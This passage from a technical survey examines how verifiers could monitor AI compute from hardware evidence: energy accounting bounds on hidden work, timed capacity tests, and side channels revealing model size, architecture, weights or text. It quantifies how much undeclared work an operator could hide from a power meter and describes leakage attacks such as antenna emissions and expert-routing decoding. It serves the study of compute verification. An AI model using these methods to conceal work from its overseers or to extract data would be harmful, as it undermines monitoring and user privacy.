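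The minimum energy per undeclared operation was measured by adding increasing amounts of undeclared work to ten-second periods with a fixed declared load. Each additional 8-bit operation on zeros raised total energy use by 0.53 pJ, and the lower confidence limit, 0.51 pJ, was used as the minimum. This is less than the 0.786 pJ in the earlier test because it excludes the power the chip draws even without the added work.

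The overhead ranged from 62.9 watts for a cold idle chip to 96.2 watts for one idling just after heavy work. Allowing 5 percent for meter error brings the uncertainty to 41.2 watts. An A100 is rated at 312 trillion operations a second with 16-bit numbers and twice that, 624 trillion, with 8-bit integers, so γ is 2.

These values give s = 1.09 ÷ 0.51 = 2.14 and b = 41.2 ÷ (0.51 × 312) = 0.26. The lines cross where the declared work uses 42 percent of the chip's capacity, and β* is 1.16. At that point an honest chip and one with undeclared work could draw the same power:

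| Component | Honest case | With undeclared work |
|---|---|---|
| Declared work, 131 trillion operations a second | 287.5 W (2.19 pJ each) | 144.4 W (1.10 pJ each) |
| Overhead | 101.0 W | 59.8 W |
| Undeclared work, 361 trillion operations a second | None | 184.3 W (0.51 pJ each) |
| Total | 388.5 W | 388.5 W |

β can exceed 1 because the capacity in the definition counts 16-bit operations, while the undeclared work in this case uses 8-bit numbers, which the chip processes twice as fast. The operator could therefore hide more than a full machine's work on a machine that is already 42 percent busy. Using the remaining 58 percent of the time at double speed yields 1.16 times as many operations as a full period of 16-bit work. If the undeclared work also had to use 16-bit numbers, β* would be 0.66.

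The 1.16 is an upper limit. It combines the most energy-efficient declared work, the lowest overhead and the most energy-efficient undeclared work, and perhaps no real chip can reach all three at once. To test how much of the limit was achievable, the team ran pairs of ten-second periods on another A100. Both periods in a pair contained the same declared work and used nearly the same energy, but one also contained undeclared work. The largest undeclared load that passed the verifier's test was 0.41 of the chip's capacity. It passed narrowly, with the declared work at 21.6 percent of capacity, where the formula gives a limit of 0.72. The true worst case for this verifier is therefore between 0.41 and 1.16, and even the lower figure is a poor result for the meter.

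Part of the gap arises because the team's programs reached only 308 trillion 8-bit operations a second, about half the rated speed. Using their measured speeds in the formula lowers β* to 0.91. The rated speed still seems better for a security estimate, because *Dissecting the NVIDIA Hopper Architecture through Microbenchmarking and Multiple Level Analysis* (2025) reports 608 trillion a second on an A100 in a test of single instructions. A better-written program than the team's might come closer to that speed.

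### What further checks and assumptions add

A verifier will usually have more than a power meter and a confirmed number format to work with. Kimpson and colleagues recalculated β* as they cumulatively added further conditions.

| Added condition | Value that changes | β* |
|---|---|---|
| Verifier confirms the declared number format | Declared cost between 1.10 and 2.19 pJ | 1.16 |
| Verifier re-runs the declared work and measures its energy | Uncertainty in declared cost falls from 1.09 to 0.05 pJ | 0.34 |
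| Undeclared work costs at least as much as two measured language-model workloads | Lowest undeclared cost rises from 0.51 to 2.53 pJ | 0.071 |
| The chip is never cold during the period | Overhead uncertainty falls from 41.2 to 31.3 W | 0.059 |

Baker and colleagues propose re-running randomly chosen parts of a program, which shows how much energy the declared operations should have used. The remaining 0.05 pJ is an assumed difference between the verifier's hardware and the operator's. This is plausible for chips of the same model, since measurements on three more A100s agreed to within 2 to 3 percent. For hardware from another manufacturer, the team uses 0.2 pJ as an example, which gives a β* of about 0.54.

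A harder condition is that the verifier must know the original work's clock speed, because the voltage depends on it. Without the clock speed, β* stays at about 1 and re-running the work achieves almost nothing. No method of obtaining it is ready for use. An antenna beside the rack might work, since circuits radiate at their switching frequency, but the team did not test one.

The drop from 0.34 to 0.071 rests instead on the assumption that the operator wants to do useful work. Nothing the verifier measures supports that assumption. Multiplying zeros takes less energy than anything else a chip can compute, but it achieves nothing, so the team measured more realistic work, one layer of the open language model Pythia-6.9B processing real text with 8-bit weights. Each added operation used 2.54 pJ in one of the two configurations they tried and 3.21 pJ in the other. They don't claim that all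 useful computation takes this much energy. If an operator found useful work that took half as much energy per operation, the limit would roughly double.

The last condition is easier to accept, because a chip that computes throughout the period cannot be cold. Even so, uncertainty about the overhead accounts for about 70 percent of the remaining 0.059. A trusted on-site measurement of the overhead would lower β* to 0.030.

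The limit of 0.059 allows about 18 trillion hidden operations a second on an A100. At that rate, the 1.8 × 10¹⁸ operations of one fine-tuning run in the opening case would take about 27 hours. A verifier who met every condition in the table could therefore not rule out roughly one such run a day on each chip, although the limit assumes 8-bit work and a researcher would normally fine-tune in 16-bit. At the same rate, a run of 10²⁶ operations would keep 100,000 chips busy for about 20 months. Power accounting is thus much better suited to catching very large training runs than small experiments, provided that the single-chip figure holds for a whole facility.

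Nobody has shown that the result from Kimpson and colleagues holds across thousands of chips. An operator can spread the declared work unevenly over them, and the formula for that case remains an open problem. Their readings also came from the A100's built-in energy counter. An external meter would also measure cooling and power conversion, which would add to the uncertainty. The counter has no published accuracy for this chip. In *Part-time Power Measurements*, Yang and Adámek (2023) found that the related built-in power sensor on the A100 and H100 samples only a quarter of the running time, and it is not documented whether the energy counter has the same gap.

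Newer chips would need their own measurements. *Dissecting the NVIDIA Blackwell Architecture with Microbenchmarks* (2025) reports that a Blackwell chip draws 16.75 watts for matrix work with 4-bit numbers and about 46 watts with 8-bit numbers. These figures measure power, not energy per operation, but a format that draws less power and may also run faster could reduce the energy needed for undeclared work and raise γ.

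### Timed tasks that test for free capacity

A verifier can give a chip tasks as well as monitor it. In *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance*, Monfared, Ganji and colleagues send a GPU tasks that normally take a known time. If the answer is correct and on time, the chip had enough free capacity for the task. If it is late, something else was probably using the chip. Each task includes fresh random numbers, so the operator cannot prepare the answer in advance.

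They tried three kinds of timed task:

- **Hash search.** The chip tries many inputs to a scrambling function until one gives a result below a target. This uses many parallel threads and a lot of memory.
- **Sequential task.** The chip squares a large number again and again. Each step needs the result of the previous one, so extra processors cannot shorten the chain.
- **Matrix task.** The chip multiplies large random matrices on the same specialized units that do most of the arithmetic in AI models.

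Checking an answer has to be much cheaper than producing it. For the matrix task, the verifier multiplies both the claimed product and the original matrices by a random list of zeros and ones and compares the results. For a matrix with n rows and columns, this takes a number of operations proportional to n², while the full multiplication takes one proportional to n³. A wrong product passes one such check at most half the time, so it passes five checks at most one time in 32. (Rounding errors complicate the comparison, and the verifier has to allow for small differences or use exact arithmetic.)

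Monfared and colleagues ran the tasks on a T4, a small data-center GPU with about 15 GB of usable memory, with and without a language model answering requests on the same GPU. The table gives the average time per task.

| Language model on the chip | Hash search, T4 | Sequential task, T4 | Matrix task, H100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19.0 s | 5.13 s | 2.26 s |
| TinyLlama, 2 GB | 33.3 s | 6.87 s | 3.00 s |
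| Qwen2.5-7B, 9 GB | 51.6 s | 9.25 s | 3.80 s |
| Llama-2, 12 GB | Not tested | 6.04 s | Not tested |
| Qwen2.5-72B, 48 GB | Not tested | Not tested | 4.69 s |

The delays are large, but one hash search is weak evidence of a delay because its duration depends on luck. Search times follow an exponential distribution, in which the spread is as large as the average. Averaging 20 searches reduces the spread to about 22 percent of the average, which is usually enough to distinguish an average of 19 seconds from one of 33, but 20 searches take more than six minutes even on an idle chip. The sequential task's duration varies far less. In a separate series of 100 runs, it averaged 5.216 seconds with a spread of 0.018 seconds, so a single run can reveal a delay.

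In the hash and matrix tests, larger models caused longer delays, but in the sequential test the 12 GB model slowed the task less than the 2 GB model did. Monfared and colleagues attribute such differences to the parts of the chip that each model uses. A delay therefore reflects competition for particular circuits, and a verifier cannot convert it directly into a number of operations. For example, the matrix task ran at about 48 percent of its normal speed alongside the 72-billion-parameter model, but this does not show that the model was using the other 52 percent of the chip's arithmetic capacity.

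Continuous tasks also draw extra power and slow the operator's legitimate work. To avoid this, the team designed a memory test that runs only occasionally. The verifier fills 60 GB of the GPU's memory with random data and, at unpredictable moments up to two minutes apart, asks for a hash that requires reading the data. If the operator has moved it to the server's main memory to make room, the answer arrives more than 350 milliseconds late, which is easy to detect even over a network with a delay of about 25 milliseconds.

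The GPU in this test had 96 GB of memory, and the test data left 36 GB free. The 2 GB and 9 GB models fit in that space without causing the large delay. The 48 GB model did not fit, so part of the test data had to move. The test therefore puts an upper limit on the memory available for other work, much as a power reading does for energy. The operator loses the use of 60 GB of memory while the test runs.

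None of these tests can identify the work that takes up the rest of the chip. The competing programs in the experiment were all language models answering requests, so the experiment did not measure how training would affect the times. A declared chat service and an undeclared fine-tuning run could both delay the matrix task, and either could fit into the free 36 GB if the model were small enough. Monfared and colleagues set no alarm thresholds in these experiments and give no error rates, so it is unclear how often ordinary variation in a chat service's load would look suspicious.

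Kimpson and colleagues also object that the tasks in such schemes run on equipment the operator controls. Monfared and colleagues propose using small rounding differences to confirm which model of GPU produced an answer. This method cannot distinguish two GPUs of the same model, so, as they acknowledge, an identical chip might answer instead. That may be tolerable for checking whether a customer has the promised type of hardware, but it is a serious gap for a verifier who wants to know what one particular chip was doing, because a data center may have thousands of identical ones.

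Timed tasks could still make power readings more informative. A task that the verifier has set and checked is declared work that certainly ran, and it takes up capacity that undeclared work would need. It raises h in the formula. A chip filled with such tasks would have a β of zero but no room for the chat service.

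## From memory traffic and emissions to a particular model

A verifier may know what kind of work a chip did, and how much of it, without knowing which model the chip ran. Identifying the model can mean finding its *size* (the number of parameters), its *architecture* (the types, order and dimensions of its layers) or, most specifically, its exact *weights*. Identifying the *data* that the model processes is a separate task, though the data sometimes leave a clearer trace than the weights do.

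In the opening case, the researcher's starting model and the two models fine-tuned from it have the same size and architecture, so an observer who worked out the size and architecture would still not know which of the three was running. An observer who could read the problems and their solutions would learn more about the experiment than one who had only the weights.

### Size from the time per token

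Decode is the best phase for estimating a model's size because the chip must read the weights again at every step. *CLOAKLM* (Jain, Go and Mahajan, 2026) describes the weights in a serving system as a read-only store, which the software loads into GPU memory when the service starts.

Suppose an H200 generates one token every 14.6 milliseconds for a single user. Its memory can deliver 4.8 TB a second, so in that time the chip can read

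0.0146 s × 4.8 TB/s = 0.070 TB = 70 GB

If the chip spends the whole time reading weights, the model takes up 70 GB. The number of parameters in 70 GB depends on the number format.

| Bits per parameter | Parameters in 70 GB |
|---|---|
| 16 | 35 billion |
| 8 | 70 billion |
| 4 | 140 billion |

Timing alone cannot narrow this fourfold range, but a launch log might, because the names of matrix-multiplication kernels often include the number format. The 70 GB figure is also an upper limit, since real programs rarely reach the memory's full speed. At 80 percent of that speed, the chip would have read 56 GB, or 28 billion parameters at 16 bits. If the operator has split the model over several chips, each chip reads only its own part, so eight chips that each read 70 GB per step would together hold a 560 GB model.

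Batching causes a bigger error for an observer who counts tokens. A chip that serves 64 users at once reads the weights once per step and produces 64 tokens. Dividing the 70 GB read in each step by 64 tokens gives 1.1 GB per token, which would suggest about half a billion parameters at 16 bits. The observer has to count steps instead, but the stream of answers leaving the building does not show where each step ends.

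The chip also reads *cached context*, the intermediate results that the model keeps for earlier tokens to avoid recomputing them. In Llama 3 70B, an open model with 70 billion parameters, the cache takes about 0.33 MB per token at 16 bits. For one user with 2,000 tokens of context, the cache is 0.66 GB, which is small next to the 70 GB of 8-bit weights. For 64 such users, it is 42 GB, and the chip reads 112 GB per step. An observer who assumed that all of this was weights would overestimate the model's size by 60 percent.

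In principle, an observer can separate the weights from the cache because the weights stay the same size while the cache grows. Here the cache grows by 21 MB per step, which makes each step about 4 microseconds longer than the last. If all 64 requests start together, the observer can extrapolate the step time back to an empty cache, which leaves only the time spent reading the weights. In a chat service, requests join and leave all the time, so the cache has no such starting point.

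*Mixture-of-experts* models complicate matters further. In these models, some layers consist of many parallel blocks, called experts, and a small component called a router picks a few of them for each token. Nuriyev and Kulp (2026), in *Expert Selections In MoE Models Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text*, work with gpt-oss-20b, an open model with 32 experts per layer, of which each token uses four. With a single user, the chip therefore reads only an eighth of the expert weights per step. With n tokens in a batch, and if the router chose at random, the share would be

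1 − (7/8)ⁿ

which is 66 percent for 8 tokens and more than 99.9 percent for 64. Real routers do not choose at random, so the actual shares would be somewhat lower. The same model thus appears to grow as more users arrive. For a single user, the time per token measures the parameters that one token uses, and the full model may be several times larger. The chip's memory sets a limit, however. An H200 has 141 GB, so a model that fits on one chip and reads 70 GB per token can be at most about twice as large as it looks.

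### Testing a declared size

The verifier's task is easier when the operator has declared a model, because the verifier only has to check whether the readings fit the declaration. Wave, the system by Xu and colleagues, does this by collecting operation and byte counts for individual GPU kernels, then searching for model dimensions that would both explain the counts and break the declared limit.

A customer who pays for a large model, for example, wants to know that the cloud company is not serving a smaller one. Wave searches for a model below the declared minimum that fits the readings, and accepts the declaration if none exists. For a declared maximum, it searches for a larger model that fits. Matrix multiplications with different dimensions can give the same totals, but this approach handles that ambiguity well because Wave only has to rule out all the dimensions that would violate the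 declared limit, without identifying the true ones.

The tests covered configurations of GPT-2, Llama and Qwen models on an H100 and two consumer GPUs. The declared limits were 0.75 or 1.25 times the true size, so the results do not establish whether Wave could detect smaller differences, such as that between 70 billion and 75 billion parameters. For the declared maximum, Xu and colleagues also tested a disguise in which the operator splits large multiplications into smaller ones. The test data contain 14 such cases, all with one fairly small layer design (widths of 1,024 and 4,096), so Wave's behavior on a large disguised model is less certain. Wave also needs per-kernel profiling, which Rahman and Tajdari consider unsuitable for continuous monitoring because it slows the job so much. A verifier could use Wave for spot checks if the operator did not know their timing in advance.

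### Known designs and unseen ones

Recovering an architecture can mean picking it from a list of known models or working it out without one. Picking one of 100 known models takes fewer than seven yes-or-no answers. Xiao, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Peering Inside the Black-Box*, calculate that a network of 100 layers with only five possible layer types could take about 10⁷⁰ forms. Identifying one of those forms would take about 232 answers, and determining the dimensions of the layers would take more.

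A method that identifies models from a list will also give a listed name to any unlisted model, unless it can return "none of these". This is a problem for a verifier because AI research often involves unlisted models, and changing the design may be the purpose of the experiment.

Several years ago, researchers were already recovering designs that were not on a list. DeepSniffer (2020) inferred the sequence of layers from the volume and timing of a GPU's memory traffic. *ML Models Are Not Ciphers* (Qaiss, Horvath and colleagues, 2026) cites it among the studies that recovered layer types and *hyperparameters*, here the settings of each layer, such as its width. Maia, Xiao and colleagues used a cheap magnetic sensor instead in *Can one hear the shape of a neural network?* (2022). Their method estimated each layer's settings separately, then adjusted them until neighboring layers were consistent.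 It worked on image networks as deep as the 101-layer ResNet-101, but the sensor had to sit within millimeters of the GPU's power cable.

Xiao and colleagues built ModelSpy, a system that uses an antenna to pick up a GPU's radio emissions from across the room. The emissions grow stronger and weaker with the chip's memory traffic, which changes from layer to layer. The team generated 2,820 architectures, some of them variants of well-known networks and the rest random combinations of layers. They trained the system on 2,560 of these and tested it on the other 260, using five consumer GPUs.

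It assigned the right layer type to 97.6 percent of the moments in a recording and got 94.0 percent of the hyperparameters right. The first figure is generous because long layers count for more than short ones. The team also counted the insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn the predicted sequence of layers into the true one. These averaged 14 per 100 layers overall and 20 for ResNet-101. Maia's method, designed for clean signals at close range, needed 49 on the same distant recordings.

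ModelSpy's accuracy depends a good deal on how closely the training conditions match the target:

| Condition | Layer types correct | Hyperparameters correct |
|---|---|---|
| Training and test on the same GPU model | 97.6% | 94.0% |
| Test on another GPU of the same generation | 86 to 92% | 80 to 84% |
| Test on a GPU of the other generation | 71% | 68% |
| Training with PyTorch, test with TensorFlow, a rival library | 67% | 65% |
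| Training with both libraries, test with TensorFlow | 95% | 92% |

The same layer leaves a different trace when another library runs it, so an observer needs matching reference information to interpret the trace, as with introspection tools. Adding examples from the other library solves most of the problem, but the observer must know which library to add.

"Unseen" also has a narrow meaning in these tests, where each architecture was a new arrangement of layer types that the system had already learned. Xiao and colleagues acknowledge that the system has difficulty with layers or settings missing from its training data. A laboratory that invented a new kind of layer would therefore be harder to observe than one that rearranged existing ones.

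No one has demonstrated any of this on a large language model in a data center. The closest test used BERT, an early language model that fits on one consumer GPU. The team also recorded emissions from newer language models and could see their layers in the signal, but did not report reconstructing them. When several GPUs share a model, each emits its own signal. The team suggests using several antennas but leaves that to later work. Thousands of identical chips in a data center would also produce much more interference than a single chip in an office.

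Large language models repeat the same layer dozens of times, so a handful of numbers describes most of the design. This should make them easier to identify, but popular designs share those numbers. Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, two open models from different companies, both have 32 layers with widths of 4,096 and 14,336. Their vocabularies differ, with 32,000 and about 128,000 tokens, which makes Llama's final multiplication four times as large. An observer who missed that operation could easily confuse the two models.

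### Why the weights are so hard to recover

Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Paper* describes an architecture as essentially the precise order and layout of the mathematical operations, and the parameters as numbers that those operations use. Two *checkpoints* of one architecture, meaning two saved sets of weights, therefore launch the same GPU kernels with the same grid sizes, operation counts and byte counts. The checkpoints may produce answers of different lengths, but that changes only how often the steps run, and different questions from users would have the same effect.

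The values do affect the chip's power slightly, as the measurements of energy per operation showed. Analysts of encryption hardware have long used such effects to recover secret keys. Their usual method, *correlation power analysis*, is to find the candidate value for the secret that best explains how the power changes as the inputs change. Several groups have applied it to neural networks, with limited success. According to Qaiss and colleagues, earlier work recovered only a few weights, either from the first layers of small models or by assuming that the preceding weights were already known.

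Qaiss and colleagues asked whether better measurements would solve the problem. They simulated an observer with complete knowledge of the architecture, known inputs and a noiseless signal, which no real observer has. Under these conditions, fewer than ten recordings are enough to recover the full key of AES, a standard encryption method, but 150,000 recordings of an image-recognition network with only eight layers still left some weights wrong.

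Part of the difficulty comes from rounding. In 16-bit arithmetic, the representable numbers between 8 and 16 are about 0.0078 apart. If a running total is 8 and the chip adds either 0.002 or 0.003, the result rounds back to 8. Two slightly different weights can therefore leave the same trace, and no measurement on that input can distinguish them.

A second difficulty is that the method relies on the network's numbers varying from one input to the next, and those in the later layers vary less. This happens because a classifier gradually discards whatever it doesn't need for its answer, whereas encryption scrambles its data so that they look random. Photographs worked better as inputs than random noise did, probably because they keep the later layers more varied. Errors also accumulate, because the calculation for each weight uses the weights already recovered.

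An approximate copy that classifies about as accurately as the original was much easier to obtain. It took 5,000 noise-free recordings for the eight-layer network and 20,000 for one with 11 layers, but 200,000 were not enough for one with 21. The number of recordings required rose exponentially with depth, while the number of weights had little effect. A small amount of noise could raise the number of recordings a hundredfold, and at a realistic noise level, recovering even the first layer took more than ten million. Language models have dozens of layers with several large multiplications in each, so extracting their weights from power readings looks out of reach for now.

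A verifier who already holds two candidate checkpoints may be able to tell which one is running by comparing the readings with reference recordings of both, without extracting anything. That is a far smaller task, but Qaiss and colleagues did not test it. Their result on rounding suggests one obstacle, since fine-tuning often changes a weight only slightly and small changes are the most likely to disappear. The verifier would also need the users' prompts, to run both checkpoints on the same inputs as the operator.

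### Traffic that carries the weights themselves

The PCIe bus between the main processor and the GPU carries the weights themselves, so an observer who records its traffic does not need to work out how each number affects the power draw. Jain, Go and Mahajan cite an earlier attack, Hermes, which rebuilt neural networks without loss from recorded PCIe traffic alone.

The tap has to be recording when the weights cross the bus, though. A serving system loads its weights once and may then run for weeks. For the researcher's 3-billion-parameter model, the load is 6 GB at 16 bits, which takes about a tenth of a second at the bus's full speed. When a fine-tuning run ends, the software normally saves the new weights, which cross the bus in the other direction. A tap that recorded both transfers would capture the model before and after the run, which would support the model-level claim that a particular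 run changed one particular checkpoint into another. A traffic counter on the same bus would at best show 6 GB in each direction, which is one more clue to the model's size.

Raw bytes carry no labels for layers or matrices. Jain, Go and Mahajan explain that common software unintentionally reveals this structure. It stores weights in large continuous regions and reads them in a predictable order for speed, and this regularity is enough for an observer to infer where each layer begins and what shape it has.

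Their own system, CloakLM, removes that regularity by shuffling the weights and scattering them over physical memory, while the serving software keeps a map of their locations. They report speeds close to normal with Llama and Qwen models. CloakLM is meant to protect a company's model from thieves in a rented data center, but an inspector who captured the same bytes would face the same difficulty, which is another instance of the strong semantic gap.

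Encryption is a more familiar barrier. On recent NVIDIA chips, *confidential computing* encrypts traffic between the processor and GPU, and between GPUs within the protected group. The weights stay unencrypted in the GPU's own memory, where access controls protect them, because decrypting them at every step would be too slow. Jain, Go and Mahajan estimate that such protection increases response time by about 10 to 20 percent, and they believe that most serving runs without it. If that changes, a tap will capture encrypted bytes unless the operator hands over the keys. If the bytes are readable, a verifier can identify the model from a short hash of its weights, without keeping a copy.

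### Familiar and unfamiliar text

Launch logs and byte counts are the same for any text of the same length, but two lines of research show that more detailed observations sometimes vary with the text's content.

*TRANSCOPE* (Kalyanapu, Asher and colleagues, 2026) examines whether a processor behaves differently when a model receives text like its training data. The researchers ran models on Intel processors, not GPUs, and read more than 290 hardware counters. Running time hardly changed between familiar and unfamiliar text, but some counter readings did.

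The cause lies in the model's first step, which is to look up its input in a large table. A program called a *tokenizer* cuts the text into tokens and gives each a number, which the model uses to find the token's row. Tokens that were common when the tokenizer was built tend to have low numbers, so their rows lie close together. In the paper's illustration, "China" and "virus" are 283 rows apart, or about 0.9 MB in one version of BERT. "Kyiv" and "invasion", from a later news story, are 9,427 rows apart, or about 29 MB. When the rows are scattered over more pages of memory, the processor has to consult its page tables more often. In one test, it did so about 20 more times in a calculation that took 52 million clock cycles.

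In the easiest comparison, between real text and random tokens, a classifier fed with the counters was right more than 90 percent of the time for most models. Distinguishing two kinds of real text is a more useful test, and the team tried it with company e-mails and descriptions of medical research. The text of the paper gives an accuracy of 98 percent, but the detailed results for the three smallest models range from 67 to 80 percent. For these comparisons, the team had built a tokenizer from one of the two collections, which should make the difference easier to detect.

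Kalyanapu and colleagues present the method as a possible source of evidence in copyright cases, but their own explanation of the signal is a reason for caution. The signal reflects how common the words were when the tokenizer was built, so a new article in everyday language could look familiar even if the model had never seen it. The method also assumes that the auditor runs the model on their own processor and chooses every input, so it does not let an outsider learn what data a training run in somebody else's data center is using.

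### Text from the choice of experts

Mixture-of-experts models leak more, because the router's choices depend on the text. For each token, gpt-oss-20b picks 4 of 32 experts in each of its 24 layers. There are 35,960 ways to pick four from 32, so the choices can carry about 15 bits of information per layer, or at most 363 bits across all layers. The choices are very unevenly distributed, and Nuriyev and Kulp estimate that they carry no more than 206 bits. Identifying one token in a vocabulary of 201,088 takes fewer than 18 bits, so the choices could identify the token even if much of the information is repeated between layers.

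Nuriyev and Kulp tested this by running the model on 100 million tokens of web text and recording which experts it chose. They then trained a second model to reconstruct the text from those choices. A simple version that processed one token at a time recovered 63.1 percent of the tokens. A version that processed 32 tokens together recovered 91.2 percent on text it had not seen in training. Random errors in the recorded choices lowered the accuracy but did not eliminate it.

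These figures assume a perfect list of choices, which Nuriyev and Kulp did not obtain from hardware. They point to earlier work that inferred the active experts from GPU performance counters, and they regard power and emissions as plausible sources. In *GATEBLEED*, Kalyanapu, Asher and colleagues did read a router's choice from hardware, by timing a matrix unit inside an Intel processor. Their model had only two experts, deliberately built with different numbers of layers. When one expert had at least eight more layers than the other, they identified the choice every time. When the difference was two layers, they were right 46 percent of the time, no better than chance. The experts in large language models are normally the same size, so timing alone would reveal little about which one ran.

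Batching also protects the text. With 64 tokens in a batch, nearly every expert in a layer is active at every step, so seeing that an expert is active tells an observer almost nothing about any one token. The load on each expert may still reveal something about the batch as a whole. *Multilingual Routing in Mixture-of-Experts* finds that the early and late layers of such models route tokens in language-specific ways. An observer who could measure the load on each expert might therefore learn which languages a service handles without reading any messages. The load is easiest to measure when each expert has its own GPU, because each GPU's activity then corresponds to a single expert.

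Some facts about a training run are therefore easier to recover from hardware observations than others. If the researcher in the opening case had fine-tuned a mixture-of-experts model, the two sets of solutions would have produced different choices of experts. An observer with a complete list of those choices, and enough examples from the same model to train a decoder, might recover much of the text and judge from its style whether a person or a model had written it. Accuracy might be lower than in the main test, because the solutions are about 500 tokens long and the test used 32. The observer might still be unable to tell whether the run had started from version 1 or version 2 of the company's model, which the researcher's notebook records in one line.

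## From runs to experiments and research goals

An observer who has identified the model, and perhaps read some of its training text, still has only a list of runs. To find an experiment in that list, the observer has to work out which runs somebody meant to compare. Knowing the comparison is not enough to determine the research goal, because two people can want the same comparison for different reasons.

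### What each field leaves on the hardware

In the opening case, with its two fine-tuning runs and two evaluations, the fields of the research record leave very unequal traces.

| Field | Trace | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Question | None | All of it |
| Starting model | 6 GB of weights crossing the bus at the start | Which version, unless a tap copies the bytes |
| Data | Number and length of the examples | Who wrote the solutions |
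| Code and settings | Number of steps, time per step | Learning rate and random seed, unless a log saves readable arguments |
| Runs | Start, end and GPUs used | Little |
| Comparison | Two evaluations of the same shape | Whether anyone compared the scores |
| Result | None at the time | Both scores |
| Interpretation | Perhaps a repeat | The reason for it |
| Responsibility | None | Who proposed, ran and approved the work |

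If the test program submits the 1,000 problems one at a time and in a fixed order, the size of each prefill depends on the length of the problem. A launch log would contain the same sequence of a thousand sizes after each training run, which is very unlikely to happen by chance. The observer could conclude that both new models were given the same test. That is good evidence of a comparison, although a company choosing between two candidates for release would test them in the same way.

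Counting the correct answers takes the main processor a fraction of a second and uses no GPU, so someone observing the hardware can infer the result only from what runs next. If two more training runs with the same number of steps start the following morning, the first result may have been inconclusive, or a disk failure may have destroyed the first two models.

### The same run for different purposes

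Pairs of jobs that differ in a single field show more exactly where the purpose drops out.

Suppose one company wants its chat model to refuse more requests, and another wants the same model to refuse fewer. Both use preference training, a kind of fine-tuning in which each example has a prompt and two answers, one marked as better. The program raises the probability of the better answer relative to the other. Both companies use the same 10,000 prompts, each with a refusal and a helpful answer, and only the marks differ. The two runs process the same tokens in the same number of steps, with the same GPU kernels, grid sizes and byte counts. Only the values being multiplied differ, and an observer would need reference recordings of both versions to interpret their slight effect on power. A tap that copied all the text from the bus would capture both answers to every prompt, but their order may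 be the only sign of which is better, and the meaning of that order is a convention in the code.

(Ordinary fine-tuning, which uses only the wanted answers, is less evenly matched. Refusals tend to be short, so a training set full of them would contain fewer tokens. But so would a training set of one-word labels.)

Suppose a model is trained by reinforcement learning to write programs. One reward rule gives a point for every program that passes its tests, while another gives a point only if the program also contains a hidden security flaw. The scoring can run on the CPU while the GPU waits. With the same random seed, the model writes the same first batch of programs under both rules. After the first update, the two models begin to differ, and their hardware traces may too. If one rule favors longer programs, decoding takes longer as the run goes on, and a hardware counter could register that.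 An observer could then detect an effect of the rule but couldn't identify the rule from it, because many different rules make answers longer. Two rules with opposite aims might also leave the length unchanged.

The hardest runs to tell apart are a product update and an identical run that serves as a *control condition*, the unchanged case with which a researcher compares a new method. Both can use the same program, data, starting weights and seed, in which case any difference between their traces comes from chance, such as a warmer chip. The evidence for each run's purpose lies outside the run. The product's weights are sent to the serving machines, while the control is accompanied by another run that differs from it in one respect.

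Wang and colleagues' power recordings are a real example of this. The researchers fine-tuned Llama, Gemma, Qwen and other models with batch sizes from 1 to 32 and sequence lengths from 128 to 2,048 tokens. A perfect launch log would show ordinary fine-tuning of well-known models, but they wanted the power traces, and the fine-tuned models were a by-product.

### A limit that no instrument removes

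Information theory puts a bound on such inferences. Let G be the goal, W the program and data that run, and T the trace. If the goal affects the trace only through the program and data, the three form a chain, G → W → T, and the *data-processing inequality* applies:

I(G; T) ≤ I(G; W)

I stands for mutual information, the average number of bits that one quantity provides about another. The trace therefore cannot contain more information about the goal than the program and data do. The program and data are the same for the product update and the control condition, so both sides of the inequality are zero, however fast the probe or large the classifier.

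In most cases the goals lead to somewhat different programs or data, and the traces differ a little. The *total variation distance* measures by how much:

TV = ½ Σ |p(t) − q(t)|

Here p(t) and q(t) are the probabilities of a trace t under the first and the second goal, and the sum runs over all possible traces. TV is 0 if the two goals produce every trace equally often, and 1 if no trace can come from both. When both goals are equally likely beforehand, the best an observer can do is name the goal that makes the observed trace more probable. That guess is right with probability

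½ Σ max(p(t), q(t)) = (1 + TV) / 2

Suppose the answers get longer in 60 percent of runs under the first reward rule and in 50 percent under the second, and nothing else in the trace differs. TV is then ½ × (0.1 + 0.1) = 0.1. An observer guesses the first rule when the answers get longer and the second rule otherwise. The observer is right in 60 percent of runs under the first rule and 50 percent under the second, which averages 55 percent, compared with 50 percent for a coin toss.

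An observer with many runs can do better than the bound for a single run. With 100 independent runs that all use the same rule, the observer can count how many show longer answers and guess the first rule if at least 55 do. That guess is right about 84 percent of the time. But the observer has to know the 60 and 50 percent rates beforehand, which requires reference runs under both rules, and has to know that the 100 runs belong together. If TV is exactly zero, more runs don't help.

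The trace is even less useful when one rule is much more common than the other. If only one job in twenty uses the first rule, seeing longer answers in a run raises the probability of that rule from 5 percent to about 6. The second rule is still the best guess, whatever the trace shows.

The argument's weak point is its assumption that a research goal affects the hardware only through what happens inside a run. A goal can also influence when a job starts, how many chips it gets and what runs before and after it. A product update may have reserved machines and a deadline, while a side experiment may have to wait for an idle GPU. An observer who records only the inside of one run misses these effects, which are the main reason to look at many jobs together.

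### Launches that belong to no single task

The launches described so far each belonged to one run, but a serving system puts many users' requests into one batch and advances them all with the same launches. A batch of 64 requests might include 60 from customers, three from an AI agent planning an experiment and one from a benchmark. Each multiplication by a weight matrix then handles 64 rows at once and belongs to no single task. Separating processes is easier in virtual machine introspection, because a change of page tables marks each switch between them.

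There is also no single correct way to divide a decode step among the requests that share it. For the model with 70 GB of weights and 64 users, each with 0.66 GB of cached context, one step reads 112 GB. An equal split assigns 1.75 GB to each request, so the agent's three requests account for 5.25 GB. But if the agent stopped, the step would read only 2 GB less, because the other users would still need all the weights. A rule limiting the computation a company uses for research would have to state which of the two figures counts.

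The serving software keeps a list of which request occupies which row, since it has to return each answer to the right user. That list is in the main processor's memory, and an observer with a suitable key could read it much as a monitor reads a process list. The observer would get request numbers and perhaps customer accounts, but these alone would not show what the requests were for.

### Research that consists of inference

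Much of AI research now looks like a chat service because a language model carries it out. *ComputeWise* (Pakhomov, Pakhomova and colleagues, 2026) describes experiments in which an agent gets a question and a few GPUs and does the rest itself, from writing the experiment code to choosing each new run based on earlier results. The agent's reasoning is all prefill and decode, and it is a very small part of the activity. In one run, the agent's tokens cost about $2, while the GPU time it held would have cost about $520. A verifier who ranked jobs by size would concentrate on the training runs and ignore the conversation in which the agent decided what they were for.

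The sampling stage of reinforcement learning raises the same difficulty on a larger scale, because it differs from a chat service mainly in where the answers go.

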